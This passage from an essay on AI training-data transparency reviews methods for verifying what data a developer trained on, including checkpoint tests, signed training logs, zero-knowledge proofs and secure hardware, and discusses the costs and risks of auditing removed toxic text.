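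*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test of whether a model was trained on the data its developer declares. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, so the verifier checks whether each saved copy shows this effect for the data the developer says it had just seen. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

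The test can't reveal undeclared text, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for, but repeating parts of the training can. In experiments with a small model, Choi and colleagues used this method to detect a segment to which they had added 5% undeclared computer code. A toxicity filter may remove much less than 5%, and they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. The verifier also needs access to the developer's confidential data and weights.

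*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model was not trained on certain data as a problem for future research. One difficulty is that records can be forged. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a convincing forgery can make it seem that a model both was and was not trained on the same examples.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made progress on this with a program that keeps a signed log of every training update and repeats a random 1% of them. If 300 updates used undeclared text, there is about a 5% chance that the program would repeat none of them. It slowed the training of a model with 2 billion parameters by at most 19%.

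Liu and Sharma did not test anything larger. Their system depends on the developer not being able to tamper with the logging program, and it can expose a false claim that a document was left out only if the verifier has both the training data and the model. This works for an open project or an auditor with full access, but not for a member of the public checking a commercial model.

Other methods reveal less about the data but give weaker guarantees. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it, to tie a model to an approved dataset. It does not prove every training step because that takes too much computation for large models. It guarantees that the model was exposed to the approved data, but this does not show that the model was never exposed to the text a filter was supposed to remove.

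*Laminator* (2024) describes a system in which a protected part of a processor measures a property of a dataset, such as its gender ratio, and signs the result together with a hash of the data. The same approach could certify the share of documents above a toxicity threshold. But Namazi and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit information that leaks from such secure hardware.

All these techniques concern which data a developer used or what a program measured in it. People still have to read samples to judge whether the filter's criteria for toxicity were sound. A developer could combine these techniques with human review by committing to the filtered dataset, letting an auditor sample it, and then proving that training used only that dataset.

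### Secrecy, cost and the spread of removed text

Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify withholding results such as error rates. Developers object that detailed records expose trade secrets, and Gebru and colleagues accept that even a datasheet may accidentally reveal proprietary information. However, Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* argues that the AI Act requires consideration for trade secrets but not absolute deference to them.

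Hugging Face also suggests a low-effort way to describe web data by source. In FineWeb, the 1,000 largest of about 4 million domains supply 13% of the pages, and the largest 10,000 supply 28%. A developer could report how much the filter removed from each of these domains, which would show whether it had removed much of a news site or very little of a notorious forum.

Checking also costs money, especially if each language needs its own sample. A volunteer project could check its main languages and mark the others as unchecked. Checking also exposes people to abusive text, because someone has to read a sample of the removed documents. In the invented record, about a third of those would be abusive.

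Publishing all the removed text could spread it, but that risk doesn't justify destroying it, because a developer can store it securely and let auditors read a sample. For pages from Common Crawl, the developer need only keep each page's identifier and score, since auditors can fetch the text from the archive. That list should also stay confidential, because people could use it to find hateful pages.

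LAION found a partial solution for datasets that other people have already copied. Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new version and delete whatever the new one lacks. The comparison doesn't identify the 2,236 suspect links, because they are mixed in with tens of millions of other removals.
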